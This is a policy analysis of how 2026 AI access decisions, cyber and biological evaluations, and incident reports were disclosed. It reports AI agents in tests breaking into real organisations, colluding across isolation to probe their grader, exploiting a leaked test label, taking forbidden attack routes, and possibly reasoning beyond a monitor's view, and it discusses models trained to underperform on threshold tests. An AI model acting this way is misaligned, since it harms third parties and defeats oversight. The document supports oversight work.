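The official who declined in August to describe the framework reportedly said that the fact that "things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this to acknowledge that the framework was unclassified. Twelve weeks later, the government withheld the framework under Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter claimed that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

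Several explanations are possible. The official may have spoken imprecisely or meant the process in general. The withheld version may contain a classified passage, such as the coverage threshold, that the companies' version lacked. Or someone may have classified the document after August 3. The withheld framework is dated July 31, so the official was probably talking about this document, but the date doesn't show when it was classified.

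Later classification could still be proper. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classified information since 2009, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to direct the decision for each document. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. The date of classification and the name of the official responsible would therefore help a court decide which explanation is right. The government could probably disclose both without revealing any of the framework's contents.

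The August meeting makes the claim harder to understand. People normally need a security clearance to read classified documents, and although some company employees have one, it would be surprising if every participant did. If officials showed them the same seven pages without checking clearances, the government would have to explain why the text was safe for those companies but gravely dangerous for everyone else. If officials showed them a shorter version, the government could presumably have released that.

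A classified passage wouldn't normally justify withholding a whole document, because FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate. An agency could black out a secret threshold, and the rest would still show how a developer enters the process, who selects trusted partners and whether a rejected applicant can object. American judges usually defer to the government on whether disclosure would harm national security, but they can more readily question a claim that no part of a seven-page document can be separated.

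Protect Democracy had told the court that it wasn't seeking classified information, because it believed the framework was unclassified. If the court accepts the government's Exemption 1 claim, the government can argue that the group has already given up its request for the most important record in the case. The group would then have to challenge the classification itself, a much harder argument to win.

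Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none seems to have been reported since. The framework remains unpublished. The judge could ask for a fuller explanation or read the 60 pages of records in private, which would take little time. A private reading would give the public an independent check on the secrecy claims, but Protect Democracy did not ask the court to decide whether the government's AI tests were sound or its choice of partners fair.

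## Published decisions, test results and incident reports in 2026

In the first week of August 2026, while the White House was declining to describe its review framework, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might be too good at hacking for its existing controls. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out a rating of Critical, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the possible rating and a July security incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released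 the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the rule. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

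OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Outsiders would find that test much harder to apply than either condition.

OpenAI decided to give the public a version of Astra whose safeguards restrict advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get access for that work first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a level of the company's trusted access programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much difference this access makes. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit that would prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A security firm can see from these figures what it would gain by applying, and they contain nothing an attacker could use.

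The evidence for the rating is more mixed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

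OpenAI's own experts also tested Astra on real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had developed a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and how the exploits worked because some systems might still be unpatched.

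An outside company, Irregular, ran its own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These results do not clearly meet the rule's first condition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes success against two, a browser and an operating system, and its outside tester found none. A sceptical reader could conclude that the company rated Astra cautiously. That is the better mistake, since too high a rating denies some customers access only temporarily. But OpenAI has not defined "many", and a company under more commercial pressure could use the same vagueness to give a similar model a lower rating.

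OpenAI's condition for reviewing the restriction is less specific than its rule for imposing it. The company plans to allow more defensive work as its safeguards become more precise and it gets better at verifying users, but it did not give a date or a score that would trigger the change. On September 1, it would not say when the general version would arrive, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That version arrived two days later.

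The public also cannot read the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leaders relied on for the decision. The system card contains only a summary because the full version has details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold those details, but outsiders can't tell whether the summary leaves out anything else.

### Anthropic's two delays

On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training and, as a separate decision, a pause in releases. The six-week period does not apply to the pause. The table compares both decisions with the Astra decision.

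| | OpenAI: Astra | Anthropic: training delay | Anthropic: release pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Two published conditions for a Critical rating; release if safeguards reduce the risk enough | A higher standard of safety and security before training the next model | Misuse classifiers must meet the standard that more capable models need |
| Decision | General release with safeguards; advanced cyber work for selected users | Pretraining moved from November to January | No general release of new frontier models for now |
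| Evidence | Test scores, expert trials, outside tests | No incident; more time needed to protect the model and improve its alignment | Anthropic's finding that the classifiers fell short |
| Condition for review | Better safeguards and verification; no date | Progress by January, with a longer delay if it is unsatisfactory | Better classifiers; no date |

Misuse classifiers are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", but does not report a score or a pass mark. A company can publish such a figure without much risk. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from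 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an attacker doesn't learn from this which requests got through. If Anthropic published a similar figure, outsiders could tell next year whether the classifiers had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

The training delay is easier to check because Anthropic tied it to particular work. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety and security projects and setting up new computing systems to protect the weights. Someone with access to the company could confirm in January that those systems were running, without describing how they work.

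Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". METR had already shown how an outsider can summarise confidential material. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

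Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This is the most precise of the November commitments. Outsiders could check it if the company published the dates when training finished and when that research began.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing an internal "Model 2", apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release at all, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company disclosed Model 2 voluntarily, since California's law did not require it to, and the public has no way to test the model.

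### How the British institute reports cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, kept publishing results in 2026, while officials had reportedly told its American counterpart to pause. AISI reports how often a model completes a task, how far it gets through a longer attack, and how long the same work would take a person.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* uses the first two measures. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

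AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Complete attacks | 3 | 0 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |

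If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If AISI had published only "30%", without the number of attempts, the figure would have looked more exact than it was.

AISI also explained that its network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against better-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI did not treat this as evidence that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

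An attacker learns from this that such an attack is possible and roughly how much computing it takes. The network is invented, so even a list of the 32 steps would not be a plan for attacking a particular company. The published information is more useful to a hospital's security manager, who learns that an unpatched network with poor access controls is now an easy target for AI.

AISI's task-length measure is better for following a trend. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. After a year, tasks would be about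 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

Published figures for the same model sometimes differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks in a later AISI comparison, behind GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. The earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73%. A changed set of tasks or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference between its two scores, but either way, a lead of three percentage points means little.

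AISI's estimate of how far freely downloadable models lag behind closed ones in cyber work is perhaps the most useful result for judging a restricted release. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model it had tested for this work, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A developer that keeps a cyber-capable model from the public can therefore expect something similar to be available for download within a year.

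### A disagreement about Astra

One result from AISI's tests of Astra also complicates OpenAI's report that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its instructions. One of OpenAI's tests gave each model a very hard hacking task, along with a tempting but forbidden route through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried that route in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

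On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it gets from someone else. The Next Web reported that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so Astra's rate does not describe what an ordinary customer would see.

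Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had designed its test around the July incident, so Astra may plausibly have become better at avoiding that failure without becoming equally reliable elsewhere. The company had already revised the system card on September 9 to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and it recorded the revision in a dated change log. The original card carried no such warning, and without AISI's work its readers would have had only the reassuring number.

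AISI reports in the system card that, without writing down its reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.6 minutes. This ability could make it harder to monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. AISI notes that it had limited time and had not finished its tests on longer tasks, and it makes no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor.

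### Biological findings

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 broadly covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Earlier that month, Anthropic also published a report about its users. According to CBS News, the company had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

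The card describes what a model can do in tests, and the report describes what Anthropic noticed some people trying to do. Blocking someone's research prevents harm, but then nobody finds out how much Claude would have helped. A block also doesn't establish what the scientists intended, since research on vaccines and weapons can begin with the same questions.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check alone |
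|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 | The wording of the threshold; how the public model answers harmless questions on related subjects | Results from private questions or from a version without refusals |
| Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 | Whether the published tests bear on the threshold | Whether testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability |
| Anthropic stopped worrying research | Little, unless the scientists or their institutions come forward | The conversations, the reasons for each block, and the cases that Anthropic missed |

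Like any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the claim about CB-2 needs the strongest support. Claims about blocked misuse also deserve some caution, because they make a company's safeguards look effective and necessarily leave out anyone the safeguards failed to catch. An independent reviewer could read a random sample of the blocked conversations and report how many looked dangerous, without naming a pathogen or a scientist.

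OpenAI reached a similar pair of conclusions about Astra, treating it as High in biology and chemistry, the level for helping novices with known threats, but not Critical. Its system card shows how much such a judgement can depend on how a test is scored. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert mark of 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, Astra gained about 16 questions and its score rose to 90%, above the expert mark.

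On a separate set of 322 virology questions, how refusals were counted hardly mattered. Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct, compared with the company's expert mark of 31%. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, tested the model on its own version, excluded refusals, and got 58%. Readers can trust this finding more than most because an outside group got nearly the same result by a different method.

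The evidence that Astra is not Critical is weaker. The model scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI used for that level, including one on predicting how changes to a harmless virus would affect the virus. But OpenAI set those thresholds through internal discussion and outside advice, calls them preliminary, and expects to change them. It also admitted a fault in an older test that it was retiring. The test's designers had left a label in the software, and some unfinished versions of the model had used it to work out how many correct answers each question had. Other developers can now look for the same mistake, and disclosing it doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

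OpenAI withheld three detailed scenarios, each combining a pathogen with a type of attacker, and cited the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on information hazards. It showed the scenarios to selected outside experts for comment, which corresponds to the middle tier of the Forum's scheme.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility for it on July 21, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report. METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day.

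The other incident took longer to come out. An online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed without authorisation in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten weeks after the access and between 10 and 40 days after finding out. For comparison, California law sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, though the Medicare access may not meet its definition of one.

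A company can have good reasons to delay telling the public about a breach, but those reasons are much weaker when it comes to telling the system's owner privately, which is the first step in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The owner can look for other intruders and warn the people affected, and is often the only one who can find out whether anyone's records were exposed.

The reports on Hugging Face were useful mainly because they described how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mostly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

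Another developer can act on this without knowing which flaw the agents used. It can check whether its own test agents can leave messages in a shared place, and whether they can reach the program that grades them.

Some of OpenAI's conclusions about the incident remain hard to check. In September, the company said it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, based on tests it ran afterwards, but it did not include the test results. The METR and Redwood investigation is stronger evidence because outsiders wrote it, but outsiders depend on OpenAI's records for most of what the agents did and wrote, so their account can only be as complete as the records the company supplies.

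### Other incident reports

OpenAI's July statement was the first of several. On July 30 Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's staff discovered the break-ins by going through 141,000 test runs, and the company did not name the organisations. On August 5 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had got into another company's systems. Meta blamed a faulty set-up during testing by Irregular, which let the model reach the internet. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement may have prompted the others to look, but this isn't clear.

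Meta's disclosure also gave new relevance to Irregular's statement in the Astra system card that it had tested Astra without access to the public internet. Few readers would have cared about this detail in July, but by September internet access was one of the first things to look for in any report of a cyber test.

AISI had to report an incident in its own testing. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as it often does to see what a model is capable of. It published a full technical report, and on October 1 it described the security changes it had made since and the work still to do. Governments and the public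 rely on AISI to judge other people's models, so disclosing the incident could have badly damaged its reputation. That it did so anyway makes its other reports somewhat easier to believe.

Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It did so in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about the break-ins. By then, other developers had spent two months tightening their test environments without knowing about them.

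Outsiders sometimes find signs of an incident before any company reports one. On September 28, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those in earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but Transluce did not "confidently attribute" these attempts to the company. OpenAI could search its logs for the agents and publish the answer without revealing anything about how the website works.

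## Proposals for a minimum public record

Throughout 2026, companies and agencies mostly decided for themselves what to publish about an access decision or incident. Several proposals that year would standardise at least part of that record. They came from staff at a cable company, an independent consultant, a think tank, members of Congress and OpenAI.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

The Comcast essay that Aspen Digital published in May calls for public rules on early access to models with strong cyber abilities, but not for heavy regulation or licensing. De Mooy wrote her five questions in August as a test for the federal review framework. That summer, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the June suspension of Anthropic's models had made the voluntary process compulsory in practice, and that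 Congress should write the rules.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A separate Obernolte bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July with detailed rules on redactions and emergency restrictions.

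| | Aspen Digital | De Mooy | Center for American Progress | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for early access | Based on risk, with a public application process | Published criteria | Not specified, but warns of political favouritism | Not covered |
| Threshold | None for models | Public categories of ability and standard of evidence; some technical detail classified | "Clear processes and requirements" | Developers publish their own; an emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
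| Time limit | Access in phases, no dates | A maximum, then release by default | Restrictions should be temporary | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable |
| Written reasons | Not covered | For every outcome | Mandatory disclosure of restrictions | For every final order |
| Appeal | Not covered | To another government authority | To the courts, with a possible override by Congress | A hearing, then a federal court |
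| Public statistics | Not covered | Yearly: models reviewed, durations, outcomes | Not covered | None on access decisions |

The two proposals that discuss secrecy most directly both limit it to technical information. The Comcast proposal calls for visible rules without publishing sensitive technical details. De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

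The main gap is the list of recipients. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, denies it to the Democratic National Committee, and keeps both decisions secret. The FRONTIER Act would not cover this case, because its emergency-order rules apply to restrictions on a developer rather than favours to a customer. It would also let a developer postpone its public report on a model that customers receive under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department gets the report. California already requires a public report for a restricted release.

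The Great American AI Act draft would at least require large developers to provide their models to eligible maintainers of critical open-source software for security work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also let CISA pay those maintainers to write patches. Project Glasswing ran into trouble with patching.

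De Mooy wants thresholds that let a developer predict before training ends whether its model will face review. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 computing operations but not lower it, although better algorithms may produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. The Act defines large developers more carefully, as companies that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition could cover a heavily funded start-up that the states' $500 million revenue test would miss.

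De Mooy would require a review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act's similar rules for emergency orders, the Commerce Department must list what would end the restriction, and it can renew a final order after 90 days only with a new finding based on current facts. A developer can ask for a hearing, where the department must show adequate evidence for the order.

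But only final orders must be public. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count, and a provisional order of that length could start and finish without any official notice to customers. No proposal in the table explicitly lets an organisation appeal when a developer or the government refuses it access. The omission is especially strange in the Comcast essay, which includes the complaint that excluded organisations have to guess why.

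Both House texts faced obstacles. Akin Gump reported that in June a commission of House Democrats opposed the Great American AI Act draft as it stood, the Republican majority leader worried that it protected innovation too little, and the Senate had no comparable proposal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely stop states from imposing new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. It includes its own annual audit requirement, but a weak federal rule could still replace a stronger state one.

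### OpenAI's case for wider access

In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* presented an action plan whose aims include spreading defensive tools more widely and coordinating with government. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), the company considered restricting frontier models to a small group of approved partners the wrong approach, and preferred to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

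OpenAI's plan ties access to an applicant's identity, intended use, security and likely contribution to defence, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. More trusted users also face identity checks and sign a legal statement. These criteria would suit a public rule if OpenAI explained how much each one counts.

Accepting more applicants gives fewer people reason to complain of favouritism, and it also brings OpenAI more customers. The Comcast paper instead proposes adding recipients in phases, so that repairs can start before access spreads. The shortage of patches in Project Glasswing supports this caution, at least for open-source software.

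### Who can check the withheld evidence

Publishing a decision and its reasons does not prove that the withheld evidence supports the decision. Reviewers with security clearances can read classified results and question the people who ran the tests. The House proposals would give licensed verifiers similar work inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report any material limit on its access. The Commerce Department and the developer would receive the verifier's assessment at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

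The bill also improves on Illinois by giving someone other than the developer a say over redactions in these reports. If the Attorney General, for example, thinks a redaction is too broad, the Commerce Department has 30 days to review it and may read the full text. But members of the public can't start a review, the bill exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, and the developer hires the verifier.

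Cleared reviewers can miss problems outside their instructions, as happened when a panel examined the Clipper chip's cipher but not its protocol. They can also miss a model's abilities if officials let them question it but not train it further or give it tools. Probably few people have both a clearance and the right technical knowledge, and many of them will have worked for the agencies or companies they review. A public note should therefore list what the reviewers saw, what they had to decide, how they voted and any recent employers with an interest in the result.

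If the reviewing authority failed to publish its required reports, De Mooy would have it notify Congress or an inspector general, an independent official who audits a government agency and reports to its head and to Congress. She would also create a public log of waivers and extensions, and send the programme back to Congress for renewal if the failures continued.

Inspectors general are good at finding out whether officials followed a procedure but less suited to judging the quality of a virology test. Each normally covers one agency, while the federal review involves several. The Treasury secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry on certain national security grounds, although Congress then receives an explanation. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

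Legislators can receive details that would be unsafe to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would get a copy of every emergency order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if needed. The copies would go to the commerce and judiciary committees rather than the intelligence committees, so some of the members and staff might have little experience with secret cyber evidence. Legislators depend on the agency's account, and a committee led by the president's party may not question it very hard. A member who thinks a classified finding is wrong may be unable to explain why in public. The bill also wouldn't require officials to report which customers they had approved, so the committees could learn about every emergency order and still not discover that officials had granted access corruptly.

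### Evaluators who can publish

Outside evaluators can report a problem even when neither the company nor the government wants to. Transluce, the lab that described the attempts on a Canadian website, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that treats two kinds of finding differently.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that attackers could soon exploit and that the developer has a specific way to fix. This includes the most serious safeguard failures, such as a jailbreak that works for almost any dangerous request. Transluce generally warns the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is working in good faith on a fix.

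Most other problems are behavioural flaws, such as deceiving or flattering users. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. If the developer couldn't fix the flaw soon, and publishing it would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much, there is little reason to wait.

The policy lets Transluce withhold biological or other details if disclosing them would do more harm than good. Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts that exposed a weakness. If a company sees every prompt, it can block those exact prompts without fixing the weakness, so Transluce needs prompts the company hasn't seen to test the repair.

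Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. But Transluce warns that a nondisclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own policy. An evaluator with a good policy can therefore still be barred from publishing by the contract that gave it access.

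The evaluator's right to publish would have to be protected in its contract with the developer, or in a law that overrides the contract. The evaluator could send a draft to the developer, which would have perhaps 14 days to identify specific dangerous details. An independent specialist could settle disagreements about those details. The developer could not veto the conclusion, the description of limits on access, or the disclosure that it had asked for cuts.

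Even with that protection, evaluators can miss what a developer never shows them, and a developer can stop inviting evaluators who criticize it. Evaluators may also publish too late to affect a release. For example, METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20, after Anthropic had released another model.

AISI recorded that participants in discussions between government institutes considered it an open question what evaluators should share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they made a test, which risk it covers and where its results apply. AISI summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets or jailbreak methods.

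### A cyber notice and a biological notice

The notices below are invented, including the companies, offices and numbers. A federal office makes the cyber decision and a company makes the biological one. Each notice fits in one column of a table.

| | Lantern, a model by Northfield | Willow, a model by Southmere |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Federal rule 3, public since January 2027: limits apply if a model builds working attacks on well-protected systems without human help | Company framework, section 5: limits apply unless tests rule out a rise of more than 10 percentage points in beginners' success at laboratory tasks |
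| Decision-maker and date | Director of the review office, March 1, 2027 | Southmere's head of safety, April 5, 2027 |
| Threshold result | Crossed. Lantern succeeded at 14 of 40 tasks of a published type; the line is 10. It also crossed the line on a classified test | Not ruled out. 12 of 30 beginners succeeded with Willow and 6 of 30 without it |
| Outcome | Limited deployment | General release with advanced biological help blocked; full version for vetted laboratories |
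| Reason | Software makers need time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. Blocking cyber requests for all users also blocked too much repair work | The trial was too small to rule out serious uplift. A complete ban would have stopped useful research |
| Conditions | Use on Northfield's servers, and only against systems the recipient may lawfully test; flaws go to the software's maker within 7 days | Use on Southmere's servers by named staff; a biosafety committee oversees the work |
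| Recipients | 64 of 151 applicants: 18 software companies, 14 open-source projects, 12 power and water operators, 11 hospitals and medical suppliers, 9 banks. 70 refused, 17 waiting | 22 of 58 applicants: 9 universities, 6 public health laboratories, 7 companies and hospitals. 31 refused, 5 waiting |
| Reviewer | Three cleared specialists with full access. All agreed that Lantern crossed the line; one preferred general release | An outside biosecurity group that read the full trial report. It supported the limits but criticised the size of the trial |
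| Appeal | Northfield or a refused applicant can apply to another agency within 14 days; answer within 21 | A refused applicant can apply to outside scientists within 30 days; Southmere accepts their ruling |
| Expiry | May 30, 2027. Northfield may then release Lantern to everyone, unless the office makes a new decision on current evidence | October 5, 2027. Southmere must publish a new decision by then |
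| Redactions, with reasons | Products and attack code: patches are unfinished. Classified tasks and score: developers could train towards them. Recipients' names: small operators could become targets | Pathogens in the test questions: the names point to dangerous agents. Tasks where Willow helped most: these show where to use it. Prompts that beat the safeguards: they still work |

Readers can use these notices to challenge the decisions. In the Willow trial, 40% of beginners succeeded with the model and 20% without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. With only 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −3 to 43 points. The result doesn't show that Willow helps, but it can't rule out a rise of more than 10 points, which is all the company's rule requires. A critic could object to the rule or ask for a larger trial without knowing which pathogens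 were in the questions.

The expiry dates work differently because the decision-makers have different powers. The federal office is restricting somebody else's product, so it should lose that power if it can't justify a new decision. Southmere can't reasonably be required to sell a dangerous version of its own model just because a date has passed, so for Willow the date instead sets a day when outsiders can ask for new reasons.

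The number of refusals is as important as the number of recipients. The eleven hospitals and medical suppliers in the Lantern group would look like a less generous share if the office had refused 40 others. A full notice would therefore include an annex that breaks down refusals by type of organisation and by reason, such as poor security or no suitable use. None of the proposals above clearly includes this.

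The redactions need review dates of their own, because the reasons for secrecy expire at different times.

| What stays withheld | Who can read it meanwhile | When someone reconsiders it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws and attack code | The software's makers and the cleared reviewers | After a patch, or 90 days after the report |
| Classified test tasks and score | Testers and cleared reviewers | When new tasks replace them, and at least once a year |
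| Names of Lantern's recipients | Reviewers and the responsible committees in Congress | When general release begins, or after six months if sooner |
| Prompts that beat Willow's safeguards | Southmere, other affected developers and the reviewer | After a confirmed repair, and in any case after 12 months |
| Pathogen names and the tasks where Willow helped most | Southmere and the biosecurity group | Every year, with no automatic publication |

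A reviewer can reconsider an item and still keep it secret. The reviewer for the pathogen names might extend the secrecy every year for decades, and should publish the date and general reason for each extension. Southmere would also have to keep the full file for as long as anyone withholds part of it. Publishing a hash of the file with the notice would let a later reviewer confirm that nobody had changed the file.

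### Gaming a published threshold

If a developer knows that ten successes will trigger restrictions on its model, it may aim for nine. It could stop training early, which may be acceptable, or train the model to fail tasks of the published type that it can still do.

A separate hidden test makes this harder. Suppose Lantern had succeeded at nine of 40 tasks of the published type but 22 of 40 hidden tasks of similar difficulty. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the office could ask Northfield to explain it. NIST has begun a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though a blind dataset doesn't have to be classified.

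The comparison wouldn't detect a model trained to fail at hacking in general, because its scores would be low on both tests. Testers would have to try other ways to bring out the ability, including further training. Hidden tests also create problems for honest developers. Northfield can't point out a badly written question that it isn't allowed to read, and can't plan precisely around a threshold it doesn't know. Testers also have to keep the two tests equally difficult as they replace old tasks.

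De Mooy's arrangement limits the damage by using the public screen to decide whether a developer faces review and the classified test to decide what happens afterwards. A small company can then at least find out whether it needs to apply. Because later training can add abilities, the review must also check for important changes after the first decision.

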